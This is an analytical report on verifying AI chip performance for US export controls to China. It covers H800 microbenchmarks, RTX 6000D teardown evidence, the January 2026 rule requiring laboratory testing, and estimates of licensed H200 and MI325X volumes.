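A microbenchmark is a small program that measures one capability of a chip, such as its memory bandwidth or the speed of one type of instruction. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a long series of microbenchmarks run on an A100, an RTX 4090 and an H800. Most of the team works at the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, in mainland China, where Nvidia could sell the H800 until October 2023.

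Nvidia sold the H800 in more than one form, and the team tested the PCIe card, which is slower than the version for large servers. The card's official 16-bit peak is 756.5 TFLOPS, compared with 989 for the server version, and its memory bandwidth is 2,039 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350. Anyone who checked the team's results against the server version's data sheet would wrongly conclude that the H800 fell at least a quarter short of its specification.

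Luo and colleagues timed the matrix units with two kinds of instruction. A group of 32 threads issues the older kind, which also runs on earlier Nvidia chips, and waits for the result. The newer kind runs only on Hopper, the H100's generation. It uses 128 threads, runs in the background, and can read its inputs directly from fast memory inside the chip.

With the older instructions, the A100 passed 95% of its theoretical peak, while the H800 averaged 62.9%. (The table's eight results for dense matrices range from 48% to 65% and average 57%, so the team must have averaged a different selection.) With the newer instructions, the H800 also passed 95%, as long as the matrices contained only zeros.

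| Card | Instruction and data | TFLOPS at 16 bits | Share of official peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Older | 311 | 99.6% |
| RTX 4090 | Older, sums kept in 16 bits | 358 | 108% |
| RTX 4090 | Older, sums kept in 32 bits | 179 | 54% |
| H800 | Older, smaller matrices | 369 | 49% |
| H800 | Older, larger matrices | 494 | 65% |
| H800 | Newer, zeros | 729 | 96% |
| H800 | Newer, random numbers, short run | 705 | 93% |
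| H800 | Newer, random numbers, continuous run | 595 | 79% |
| H800 | Newer, zeros, narrowest matrices | 158 | 21% |

Filling the matrices with zeros makes it possible to measure the speed of the circuits without the effect of the power limit. A circuit uses much of its power when bits change, and multiplying zeros changes very few of them. The H800 drew less than 200 watts on zeros, but on random numbers it soon reached its 350-watt limit and lowered its clock speed. When Luo and colleagues repeated the instructions at least two billion times, the 16-bit results fell to between 583 and 600 TFLOPS, or 77% to 79% of the peak.

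The team also recorded the clock speed, which makes the slow results much more informative. The official peak assumes 1,620 MHz, and in the continuous run that gave 595 TFLOPS the clock had fallen to 1,275 MHz. Scaling the result back up gives

595 × 1,620 ÷ 1,275 = 756 TFLOPS

which is the official figure. The matrix units were doing all the work they could in each cycle, but there were fewer cycles per second.

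The same correction explains how the RTX 4090 beat its official peak of 330 TFLOPS. Nvidia calculates that peak at 2,520 MHz, but the team's card ran at 2,710 MHz, which would give a peak of 355 TFLOPS. The H800 also exceeded its peak, by about 1%, when multiplying 8-bit integers that were all zero.

### Why a low reading proves little

A measured speed is a lower bound on what a chip can do. The H800 reached 494 TFLOPS with the older instructions and 729 with the newer ones. A tester who had only the older instructions could easily have taken 494 as the chip's limit. The test programs would have seemed trustworthy, since they reached almost the full speed of an A100. The tester would have concluded that the H800 ran at 1.6 times the A100's speed, when it reached 2.3 times with the newer instructions.

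The choice of number format can distort a test just as badly. The RTX 4090 ran at half speed when it multiplied 16-bit numbers but added the results in 32 bits, a common choice in AI work because it reduces rounding errors. At that speed, 179 TFLOPS, multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 2,860, which would put the card well below the export limit of 4,800. Its real TPP is 5,280, which is over the limit.

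A 16-bit speed of about 300 TFLOPS would suggest a score near 4,750 for the RTX Pro 5500, and 150 TFLOPS would suggest half that. But if the card, like the RTX 4090, runs at half speed when it keeps sums in 32 bits, a test with 32-bit sums would show about 150 TFLOPS even if the higher score is right. A tester would have to try several formats and instructions, note the clock speed each time, and use the highest result.

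High readings also need careful interpretation, because the manufacturers leave such small margins below the limit. The RTX 5090D's score of 4,750 is 1% below it. If one ran 8% above its official clock, as the team's RTX 4090 did, its score at that speed would be about 5,100, which is above the limit. That wouldn't make it illegal, because BIS uses the peak that the manufacturer claims. It also wouldn't show that the data sheet was false, which would require a result above the official peak after correcting for the clock.

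In tests, whole programs fall further short of the hardware's limits. Luo and colleagues wrote a matrix multiplication that used Hopper's new unit for moving data, and its speed levelled off at nearly 600 TFLOPS on large matrices. Without that unit, it reached about 450 TFLOPS.

They also ran a small language model, Llama 2 7B, with short prompts and answers. The RTX 4090 processed 527 tokens per second, the A100 488 and the H800 433. Memory speed, which the team says this kind of work depends on, can't explain the order, because the H800 has twice the RTX 4090's memory bandwidth. Delays in the software are a more likely cause. Someone who saw only this result might think Nvidia had crippled the H800.

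Memory bandwidth is easier to test. All three cards reached between 90% and 92% of their official figures, so an analyst can expect a similar share from another card and be suspicious of a result far outside that range. Other memory measurements are harder. In 2025, Luo and colleagues overturned some of the cache results in the earlier version of their study, *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024). The usual test did not properly separate the two halves of the H800's main cache, where reading from the nearer half takes 258 clock cycles and reading from the farther half takes 414.

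The study measures the H800's memory, its matrix units and the movement of data inside one chip. The results are good independent evidence that Nvidia left the card's AI arithmetic unchanged, since the H100 in the same format has the same official peak. But the study doesn't test the links to other chips, which Nvidia slowed to make the H800 exportable, or 64-bit arithmetic, most of which Nvidia also removed. Its matrix tests stop at 32 bits.

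Liu's tests of the H20 come closer, because Nvidia reduced that chip's arithmetic speed and Liu measured it running at 89% of its advertised 8-bit speed. That result makes it very unlikely that the advertised figure is too high, but it is weaker evidence that the figure isn't too low.

### Opening an RTX 6000D

GINNSOD, which sells workstations containing the RTX 6000D, published a video of the card being taken apart. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* reports that the board has places for 32 memory chips. Nvidia filled 28 of them with three-gigabyte chips, half on the front and half on the back, which confirms the card's 84 gigabytes of memory.

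It also gives the width of the memory connection. On this board, two chips share each 32-bit channel, so 28 chips need 14 channels, and 14 × 32 = 448 bits. Wccftech had already guessed this width in *NVIDIA RTX 6000D “Blackwell Pro For China” Tested*, using a benchmark that reported 83 gigabytes. Three-gigabyte chips can't add up to 83, so Wccftech assumed the true figure was 84 and calculated the width from that.

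The label on the processor identifies the die. gram.pl's *Rozbiórka RTX 6000D 84GB GDDR7*, a Polish report on the teardown, gives the marking as "G8202-891", evidently a misreading of GB202-891. It notes that Nvidia's developer pages use the correct marking for the RTX 6000D. Nvidia prints the label, so an analyst who distrusted the company would also want to measure the die, which at around 750 square millimetres is hard to mistake for another.

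Measuring the area precisely is harder. The forum post *NVIDIA GB202 Blackwell 760mm² GPU die shot revealed* (Rahul S, 2025) reports that Nvidia gives the GB202's area as 750 square millimetres, while an ASUS executive gave 761. The 1.5% difference changes the RTX 5090D's performance density from 6.33 to 6.24, which has no legal effect. But Nvidia's L20 passes its density test by only about 2%, so checking that chip would require a more precise measurement.

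Processor blocks that Nvidia has switched off are still on the die, so opening the card doesn't reveal how many of its cores work. The RTX 6000D's count of 19,968 cores, in 156 blocks, came from the benchmark. The GB202 has 192 blocks in every product that uses it, and Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* lists 188 of them as enabled on the RTX Pro 6000.

A photograph of the bare silicon doesn't show how much of the hardware is enabled. In *NVIDIA GB202 "Blackwell" Die Exposed, Shows the Massive 24,576 CUDA Core Configuration*, AleksandarK describes pictures in which the analyst Kurnal labelled the die's main parts. They show 128 megabytes of cache, although the RTX 5090, which uses this die, can use only 96. A die photograph therefore gives something like an upper bound on what the manufacturer could have enabled, while a benchmark gives a lower bound. The two can be very far apart for a chip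 designed to comply with export rules.

The teardown offers some evidence that the RTX 6000D is meant for servers. The card has a heatsink but no fans, so it relies on a server's fans for airflow, and GINNSOD had to replace the heatsink with liquid cooling to use the card in a workstation. Its power limit also seems to be about 400 watts, compared with 600 for the RTX Pro 6000. Club386 concludes that the card is a restricted version of the server edition.

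Club386 gives the speed of the RTX 6000D's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic as 97 TFLOPS. In its 2022 notes, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted ordinary operations as well as matrix operations. If it still does, the ordinary units alone give the card a TPP of 97 × 32, or about 3,100, however much Nvidia slowed the matrix units. A data-centre card with that score and a 750-square-millimetre die would fall into at least the milder controlled class. The RTX Pro 5500 has more cores than the RTX 6000D, so it is also unlikely to score below 2,400 unless its clock speed is unusually low.

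The teardown doesn't settle the RTX 6000D's memory bandwidth. Club386 gives 1,570 gigabytes per second, and Tom's Hardware about 1,400. A 448-bit connection is consistent with either figure, depending on how fast the memory runs. Club386 attributes the lower bandwidth than the RTX Pro 6000's simply to the narrower connection, so it probably assumed that the memory runs at the same speed on both cards. The Tom's Hardware figure is more plausible, since it matches the reported legal limit. A bandwidth test would show which is right. At the usual 91% or so of its rated bandwidth, the card would reach about 1,430 gigabytes per second if Club386 is correct and about 1,270 if Tom's Hardware is.

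### Checking the RTX Pro 5500's memory

An analyst can sometimes catch a mistake in a specification without opening the hardware, by checking whether the numbers are consistent with each other. One example is the 416-bit memory bus that PNY lists for the RTX Pro 5500.

Tom's Hardware lists 28 chips of three gigabytes each, 14 on either side of the board. If they share channels in pairs, as on the RTX 6000D, the possible widths work out as follows:

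| Connection | 32-bit channels | Chips, two per channel | Total with 3 GB chips | Speed per wire for 1,398 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 416 bits | 13 | 26 | 78 GB | 26.9 Gb/s |
| 448 bits | 14 | 28 | 84 GB | 25.0 Gb/s |
| 512 bits | 16 | 32 | 96 GB | 21.8 Gb/s |

Only a 448-bit connection fits the reported count of 28 chips. TechRadar's *Nvidia uses a memory 'sandwich' technique to cram 84GB GDDR7 memory* accepts the 416-bit figure and calculates a speed of about 27 gigabits per second per wire, which is possible. But the same article describes 14 chips on the front and 14 on the back, and a 416-bit connection has only 13 channels for those 14 pairs. Lilly notes that Nvidia could reach 84 gigabytes on a 416-bit connection by mixing chip sizes, but that would take 20 chips of three gigabytes and six of four, which makes 26 chips instead of 28. PNY's figure is almost certainly a mistake,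 though a photograph of the opened card would be better proof than a count in a press report.

The RTX Pro 5000 shows why bandwidth alone is not enough for this check. HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 5000 Blackwell GPU With 72GB VRAM Upgrade* listed the card with a 512-bit connection and calculated from its bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second that the memory must run at 21 gigabits per second. The arithmetic is right, but a 384-bit connection at 28 gigabits per second gives the same bandwidth.

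The memory size indicates a 384-bit connection rather than a 512-bit one. Twenty-four three-gigabyte chips make 72 gigabytes, with two chips on each of the 12 channels of a 384-bit connection. A 512-bit connection would need 16 or 32 chips, and neither number gives 72 gigabytes with two- or three-gigabyte chips unless Nvidia mixed sizes. Nvidia's July data sheet (NVIDIA, 2026) confirms that the connection is 384 bits wide.

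### Could a buyer undo the cuts?

Luo and colleagues tested the H800 as Nvidia delivered it. If an owner could later restore what Nvidia had removed, such a test would understate the chip's potential performance. The H20's ordinary 32-bit speed suggests that it still has about two-thirds of the H100's matrix units intact. If it does, and someone could restore them to full speed, its TPP would rise from 2,368 to roughly 10,400. No public evidence suggests that this is possible, but very little rules it out.

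Whether the chip's full performance can be restored depends on how Nvidia limited it. During manufacture, a chipmaker can disable part of a die by setting fuses, tiny connections that can be changed only once. It can also limit the chip through firmware or through the driver, the software that lets a computer's operating system use the chip. The driver can be replaced, but manufacturers usually protect firmware with a digital signature so that the chip accepts only their own version. This can make a firmware limit very hard to remove, although the circuits behind it still work and could be used again if someone got past the protection.

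AMD's Ryzen 5 7600X desktop processor is an example of both methods. According to 3DTested's *Latest AMD AGESA Firmware Inadvertently Disables Cores On Some Ryzen 5 7600X*, some of these processors contain a second processor die that AMD fused off and owners can't switch on. A faulty firmware update disabled cores on the working die in some of these dual-die chips, and motherboard makers withdrew the update. Different firmware should restore those cores, but it would not enable the fused die.

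Fused-off circuits are often not worth recovering. Chipmakers routinely sell defective dies with the faulty parts disabled, so some of the 36 blocks missing from the RTX 6000D probably never worked. The RTX 5090D, by contrast, has lost no cores, so its matrix units presumably work properly and Nvidia is slowing them down somehow.

Nvidia said that the cut to the A800 was permanent. It told AI Business that the hardware enforces the cut, which suggests fuses or missing connections. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed that Nvidia had used something like LHR, its earlier limit on cryptocurrency mining with gaming cards. That comparison isn't reassuring, because LHR relied on software and eventually failed.

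Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 went into production in the third quarter (Euronews, 2022). The company had disclosed the restriction on the A100 only in late August. Even if it meant its financial quarter, which ended in late October, two months is far too short to design and manufacture a new die. The A800 must therefore use the A100's die with some of its links disabled, and the circuits for full speed are probably still there.

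| Product and cut | What is known about the method | Public evidence that it is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| A800: slower NVLink | Existing die, links disabled | Nvidia's statement |
| H800: slower NVLink, little 64-bit arithmetic | Silicon basically identical to the H100's | No independent test |
| H20: slower matrix units | Inferred from the data sheet | No independent test |
| RTX 5090D: slower matrix units | Same cores and clock speeds as the RTX 5090 | No independent test |
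| RTX 6000D: less memory | Four empty positions on the board | Teardown shows the missing chips |
| RTX 6000D: slower memory | Probably a setting | No independent test |

No one appears to have published an attempt, successful or not, to reverse any of these cuts, though a company that found a way would have good reason to keep quiet about it. The best indirect evidence that the cuts are hard to reverse comes from DeepSeek, whose engineers put great effort into designing its model and software around the slow links on its H800s. They probably wouldn't have done that if there were an easy way to restore the full speed. This evidence doesn't apply to the H20 or the graphics cards, where Nvidia cut different circuits.

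Physical cuts may not be permanent either. In *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), Gamers Nexus found independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from dead boards and modify Nvidia cards by hand, so a teardown of a new card may not show what is inside every card in use.

Whether a chip's limits are permanent has mattered less under US law since October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the paragraph covering "programmable" chips with the current scores. An outside analyst can check the advertised speed behind those scores with a good benchmark. To find out whether the chip could be made to exceed that speed, the analyst would need either an explanation from Nvidia of how it limited the chip or a laboratory able to examine the fuses and firmware. The government's January 2026 testing requirement is unlikely to help with the older products, since it applies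 to chips such as the H200, which Nvidia did not limit.

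## Laboratory testing required by the January 2026 rule

For most of the chips described so far, the US government has relied on the manufacturer's own figures. Since 15 January 2026, it has required independent laboratory testing of one group of chips before export to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the test a condition for reviewing licence applications case by case. If an exporter does not agree to the test, BIS applies the earlier presumption of denial.

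BIS can approve a sale before anyone has tested the chips, because an exporter may apply with a promise to supply the laboratory's certificate later. Each shipment may leave the United States only after the laboratory has reviewed it and the exporter has sent the certificate to BIS through its online licensing system.

### Which chips qualify

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits easily. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives its 16-bit speed as 989.5 TFLOPS, which makes its TPP 15,832 (989.5 × 16). AMD's MI325X also qualifies, but AMD rates it at 1,307.4 TFLOPS, which gives a TPP of 20,918, only 82 below the limit.

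| Chip | TPP | Share of limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of limit | Under both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 75% | 3,350 | 52% | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 | 62% | Yes, but no US sales |
| B300 | at least 54,000 | 257% | about 8,000 | 123% | No |

US sales matter because a separate condition caps exports of each chip to China at half the computing power its maker has shipped to American customers in that chip. A chip made only for China, such as the H20, has no US sales and therefore no allowance. The route is for ordinary commercial products, so a chip designed to comply with export rules can use it only if its maker also sells it in the United States.

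BIS also intended to admit only chips already on the American market. According to *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), a summary by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, the rule applies to chips on commercial sale in the United States on 13 January 2026, the day BIS announced it. But that condition appears only in the agency's introduction to the rule, not in the text that amends the regulations. A slower chip launched in 2027 and sold to American customers would therefore meet the regulation as written. BIS could still refuse the licence, since it reviews applications case by case.

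### What the exporter declares

The exporter gives BIS five specifications for the chip. For an H200 in its usual server form, they would look roughly like this:

| Specification | H200 | Limit in the rule | On the laboratory's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | Under 21,000 | Yes |
| Total memory bandwidth | 4,800 GB/s | Under 6,500 GB/s | Yes |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1,028 GB/s | None | Yes |
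| Memory in the chip's package | 141 GB | None | Yes |
| Peak power at maximum TPP | 700 watts | None | No |

BIS wrote the definitions so that little bandwidth would go uncounted. All traffic between the processor and its memory chips, wherever they sit, must count as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Interconnect bandwidth covers every connection out of the package in both directions, so the H200's figure is 900 gigabytes per second for NVLink plus 128 for PCIe. It excludes links between dies in the same package, which settles, at least for this rule, the question that Biren's two-die BR100 raised in 2022.

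The exporter must also explain any change to the specifications since the chip's launch or an earlier shipment. This could be the most useful line in the declaration, because a manufacturer can change a chip's speed or memory while keeping its name, as Nvidia did when it increased the H20's memory from 96 to 141 gigabytes.

### Who may do the testing

A laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and carry out the tests there. No company from China, or from any other country under a US arms embargo, may control it. The laboratory may not hold a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else involved in the sale, and it may not profit from the export except through its testing fees.

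BIS did not specify who pays those fees, but the exporter presumably does, since it chooses the laboratory and needs its certificate. That gives the laboratory a reason to please the exporter, much as an auditor has a reason to please the company it audits.

BIS can revoke a laboratory's status at any time and for any reason, and every exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another. A laboratory that passed shipments that should have failed would therefore risk all its business in this field. But the rule does not require BIS to approve a laboratory in advance or specify a professional accreditation that a laboratory must hold. Nor does it require a laboratory to tell BIS when a shipment fails. The exporter has to submit the certificate, and a failed shipment wouldn't have one.

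The exporter also carries legal risk because it signs the other certifications itself. In *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expected licences for "any exporters with the courage and wherewithal to apply".

### Can a test show that a chip is no faster than declared?

The laboratory has to confirm that the first four specifications are "at or below" the declared values, but BIS does not specify a test method. This matters a lot for TPP but little for memory size, which a laboratory can check by counting the memory chips or filling them with data.

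Because TPP is a theoretical peak, a laboratory could take the speed from Nvidia's data sheet, multiply it by 16 and sign the certificate. That would follow the definition but add nothing to what an outside analyst can do for free.

Running the chip provides evidence, but a measured speed is only a lower bound on what the chip can do. Careless testing therefore makes it easier for a chip to pass, which is a weakness in an export control. Suppose an exporter had declared an H800 card at a TPP of 8,000. Luo and colleagues reached 494 TFLOPS on that card with the older type of matrix instruction, which would give a TPP of 7,904. A laboratory using the same instructions would have passed the card, even though its official score is 12,104.

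A careful laboratory could do much better by measuring how many operations the chip completes in each clock cycle and then multiplying by the official clock speed. The H200 has 132 processor blocks, each of which can perform 4,096 dense 16-bit operations per cycle, and Nvidia's peak assumes 1,830 MHz:

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion = 989 trillion operations per second

This avoids the problem that chips slow down under heavy load to stay within their power limit, but leaves open which clock speed to use. An H200 running nearly 8% above its official clock, as Luo and colleagues' RTX 4090 did, would score about 17,000, more than the exporter declared. BIS would presumably accept the chip anyway, but the laboratory would have to decide whether it could honestly sign.

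None of this is likely to let a forbidden chip through in the case of the H200. It would have to be a third faster than declared to reach the limit of 21,000, and Nvidia has no obvious reason to understate the speed of a product it sells everywhere. But the MI325X is only 0.4% below the limit, and good tests of the H800 measured speeds at least 4% below its official 16-bit peak. No ordinary speed test is precise enough to show which side of the limit an MI325X is on, so its eligibility depends on AMD's published figure.

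The test is best at catching substitution. If someone packed B300s in a shipment of H200s, each B300 would have a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOPS and about twice the H200's memory. Even a program that reached half that peak would run at 1,125 TFLOPS, which is impossible for an H200 at its rated clock. A reasonably careful laboratory would notice the substitution if it tested one of the substituted chips.

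### What a sample can miss

The laboratory need not test every chip. In its introduction to the rule, BIS lets the laboratory choose a representative sample but does not specify its size. Who chooses the sample matters more than most of the technical details, because a test of chips picked by the exporter would be nearly useless against deliberate fraud.

How much a random sample can miss depends on its size and on the number of altered chips. For a shipment of 10,000, the chance that a sample contains none of them is:

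| Altered chips in the shipment | 30 tested | 100 tested | 300 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 100 | 74% | 36% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 4% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |

So a laboratory that tests 300 chips will almost certainly detect a large substitution but will probably miss a tiny one. That seems acceptable, because ten faster chips among 10,000 would barely increase the buyer's total computing power, though they might be worth smuggling if a competitor wanted to take them apart.

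A bigger gap is that BIS does not require the laboratory to record serial numbers or seal the crates after the test, so the rule itself does little to ensure that the exported chips are the ones the laboratory reviewed. Customs officers or the terms of individual licences may cover this, and the gap would be cheap to fix.

### What the certificate does not cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the policy, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), described the testing as a way to verify a product's "performance and security". The rule requires the laboratory to verify only performance. Security depends on promises from the exporter and the Chinese buyer to guard the building that houses the chips, screen cloud customers and keep the chips away from military users.

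A laboratory can't check any of that. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) reports on a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company that the Commerce Department cleared to buy H200s. Reporters found its listed office empty, and the property managers had no record of the company. A certificate for New Matrix's chips could be correct in every number and still not show who was going to use them.

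Some critics want evidence from the hardware itself after export. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses Nvidia software that can indicate which country a chip is in. Prototypes of this kind are accurate to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to detect a move to another continent but not a move across Beijing. Nvidia's version also seems to work only on Blackwell-class chips, so it wouldn't help with the H200.

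### Products that need no licence

The test is part of a licence application, so products that need no licence avoid it. Oddly, these are the products whose legal status depends most on their exact specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches another sanctions-compliant GPU for China* describes the RTX 5880, a workstation card that could go to China because its TPP was below 4,800. The RTX 5090D is within 1% of the same limit, and Nvidia has not explained how it slowed the card. Neither card needs an independent test, but the H200 does, even though Nvidia did not slow it and it is 25% below its own limit.

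The RTX Pro 5500 is probably another such product, though its score and export classification are unconfirmed. If it is, Nvidia can ship hundreds of thousands of these cards based on its own figures.

Extending the laboratory test to such cards could expose those that run faster than Nvidia claims, but a speed test could not show whether a buyer can undo the slowdown later.

### Why the laboratory has to be in the United States

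TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan, so sending the finished product to the United States for testing is a detour. An American laboratory could test it in Taiwan. BIS presumably finds a laboratory in the United States easier to supervise, but a financial motive explains the requirement better.

The day after BIS announced the rule, Donald Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on a narrow set of chips. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* lists two ranges. One covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200. The other covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second, which includes the MI325X. The H100 has nearly the same TPP as the H200 but lower memory bandwidth, so the tariff doesn't cover it.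 Analysts took this as a sign that the government would approve only the two chips subject to the tariff.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) suggests that the laboratory visit may be a way around this, because a chip that enters the country for testing can be taxed as an import. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2026) makes the same argument but says that courts might not accept the workaround. Nvidia (2026) confirms in its filing for the quarter that ended on 26 July that the licences require an inspection in the United States and that the chips incur the tariff "as a result". Nvidia has not managed to pass the tariff on to its customers.

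Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions* gives a price of about $27,000 for an H200, so the tariff could come to about $6,750 per chip. The test is therefore useful to the government even if it never finds anything wrong. It can still be a real test, but the government has less reason than usual to care how thorough it is.

### The case for the rule and the case against

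BIS argues that selling the H200 under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology industry while protecting national security. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". BIS also reasons that a laboratory with no ties to manufacturers or suppliers will produce trustworthy test results.

Mint's *Trump administration enacts security rules for Nvidia’s China chip sales* reports that the administration wants Nvidia to compete with Chinese chipmakers and considers the H200 too far behind Nvidia's best products to put China ahead. Nvidia calls the policy "a thoughtful balance that is great for America" in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions*.

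Saif Khan, who worked on technology at President Biden's National Security Council and was first author of IFP's study of Hopper sales, told Reuters that the rule would let China buy about two million advanced chips. He also expected the government to struggle to enforce the rules on who may use the chips through Chinese cloud companies. CNAS calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable", and IAPS points out that BIS can't see a foundry's order book to check that Chinese orders aren't displacing American ones. BIS also has almost no leverage over the buyer once the chips are in China.

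These objections are strong, but they are mostly about the rule's other conditions. Khan's comments to Reuters don't concern the laboratory, and CNAS accepts that the laboratory provides an independent check on the chip's capabilities. The test is the only condition that an outsider can verify while the chips are still in the United States. But it addresses a worry that almost nobody had, that an H200 might secretly be a different chip, whereas critics object to China getting H200s that perform as advertised.

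### The first shipments

The laboratories had little to test at first. In July, Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that a limited number had arrived for ByteDance and Tencent. US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China.

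Nvidia's filing gives a rough upper limit on the number of chips that went through earlier. Shipments of H200s and related chips to China brought in less than 1% of the quarter's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or under $890 million. At $27,000 each, that is fewer than 33,000 chips. Nvidia blames Chinese government restrictions for the low sales and does not mention testing as a bottleneck.

Nvidia's filing does not name the laboratory or give any results, and no laboratory appears to have published its methods. The rule does not require these disclosures. The certificate goes from the laboratory to the exporter and then to BIS, so an outside analyst can't tell whether the laboratory ran extensive benchmarks or only checked the label. Publishing the method, sample size and measured speeds would reveal very little, since the H200 is already on sale around the world.

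BIS's own supervision is hard to judge for the same reason. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Their account concerns licences rather than laboratories, but BIS also decides whether a laboratory keeps its status.

Congress has concentrated on other parts of the problem. The day before BIS announced the rule, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Tang and Tran explain would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers rent through the cloud. It would leave the laboratory test unchanged. Other bills proposed by then dealt with American customers' access to chips and buyers' ties to foreign militaries, according to Mint. BIS doesn't need a new law to change the test. It issued the January rule without asking for public comment,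 and it could add a test method or drop the requirement the same way.

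## From one chip to a country's total compute

A laboratory certificate can show that an H200 performs as its exporter declared, but not how many H200s China has or how they are used. To estimate a country's total computing power, an analyst has to multiply the chip's speed by several other numbers, most of which are far less certain than the speed.

### From an order to a working chip

Some chips drop out at every step between an order and a running machine:

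Chips in use = ordered × share licensed × share shipped × share installed × share running

The work they do depends on two more figures:

Operations per second = chips in use × peak speed × share of peak achieved

An audit of the chip gives only its peak speed. Estimating what China can compute today also requires the number of chips in use, but news reports usually give the number ordered or licensed.

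To add up different products, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak compute. They divide a chip's TPP by the H100's, which is 15,824. An H20 therefore counts as 0.15 of an H100, and an RTX Pro 5500 counts as 0.30 if its TPP is 4,750. Like TPP, the unit doesn't measure memory or the links between chips.

### Nearly 900,000 licensed chips

The US government normally keeps export licence applications confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records for AI chips bound for China. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications as of 11 May. Tencent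 and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Neither outlet splits the total between them, so the compute it represents would be uncertain even if every chip were delivered. Each row of the table assumes that all the chips were the same model. The H20 row is hypothetical, since these licences were for faster chips, but it shows how much the total compute from a given number of chips depends on the model.

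| If all 879,868 chips were | TPP per chip | H100-equivalents by peak compute | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 132,000 | 1.05 million |
| H200 | 15,832 | 880,000 | 1.26 million |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 1.16 million | 1.58 million |

The licensed chips were equivalent to between 880,000 and 1.16 million H100s in peak compute. The same number of H20s would have been equivalent to 132,000. Most of this gap disappears when the chips are compared by memory bandwidth.

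Converting H20s to H100 equivalents can also lead to the familiar mistake of comparing speeds at different precisions. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* puts the H100 at 3.3 to 6.69 times the speed of the H20. The upper figure is right, but the lower one seems to come from dividing the H100's dense 16-bit speed by the H20's dense 8-bit speed (989 ÷ 296). Using the lower figure would double the H20 total to about 265,000 H100 equivalents.

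Hardly any of the licensed chips had shipped when the records ended. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that, by May, roughly ten companies had clearance to buy H200s but had received none. Nvidia's revenue figures imply that it shipped fewer than 33,000 licensed chips in the quarter to late July. That is under 4% of the licensed total and about 1% of what companies had requested, not counting any AMD shipments.

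Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* mentions some 600,000 H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong in November, waiting to enter mainland China. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion. Very few had reached Hong Kong by July, so nearly all of them would have had to arrive within four months. If the figure is right, exporters have shipped about two-thirds as many chips as the government licensed, and Chinese companies have installed almost none of them. Nvidia responded to the committee's release by saying it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

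A licence doesn't establish who will use the chips, either. Nvidia named New Matrix, the company with the empty office, and another company, Maginfra, in its applications. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called both fake, and Freedom Bunker reports that New York Times journalists found Maginfra's office empty too.

### The 50% cap

The January rule caps exports of a chip at half the amount that American customers received between its first commercial shipment in the United States and the date of the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures both amounts in aggregate TPP, which is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's TPP.

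For a single product, that choice of unit makes no difference. Every chip has the same TPP, so the cap equals half the number of units in US shipments, which is how BIS describes it in its introduction to the rule. To export 879,868 H200s, Nvidia would need US shipments of about 1.76 million.

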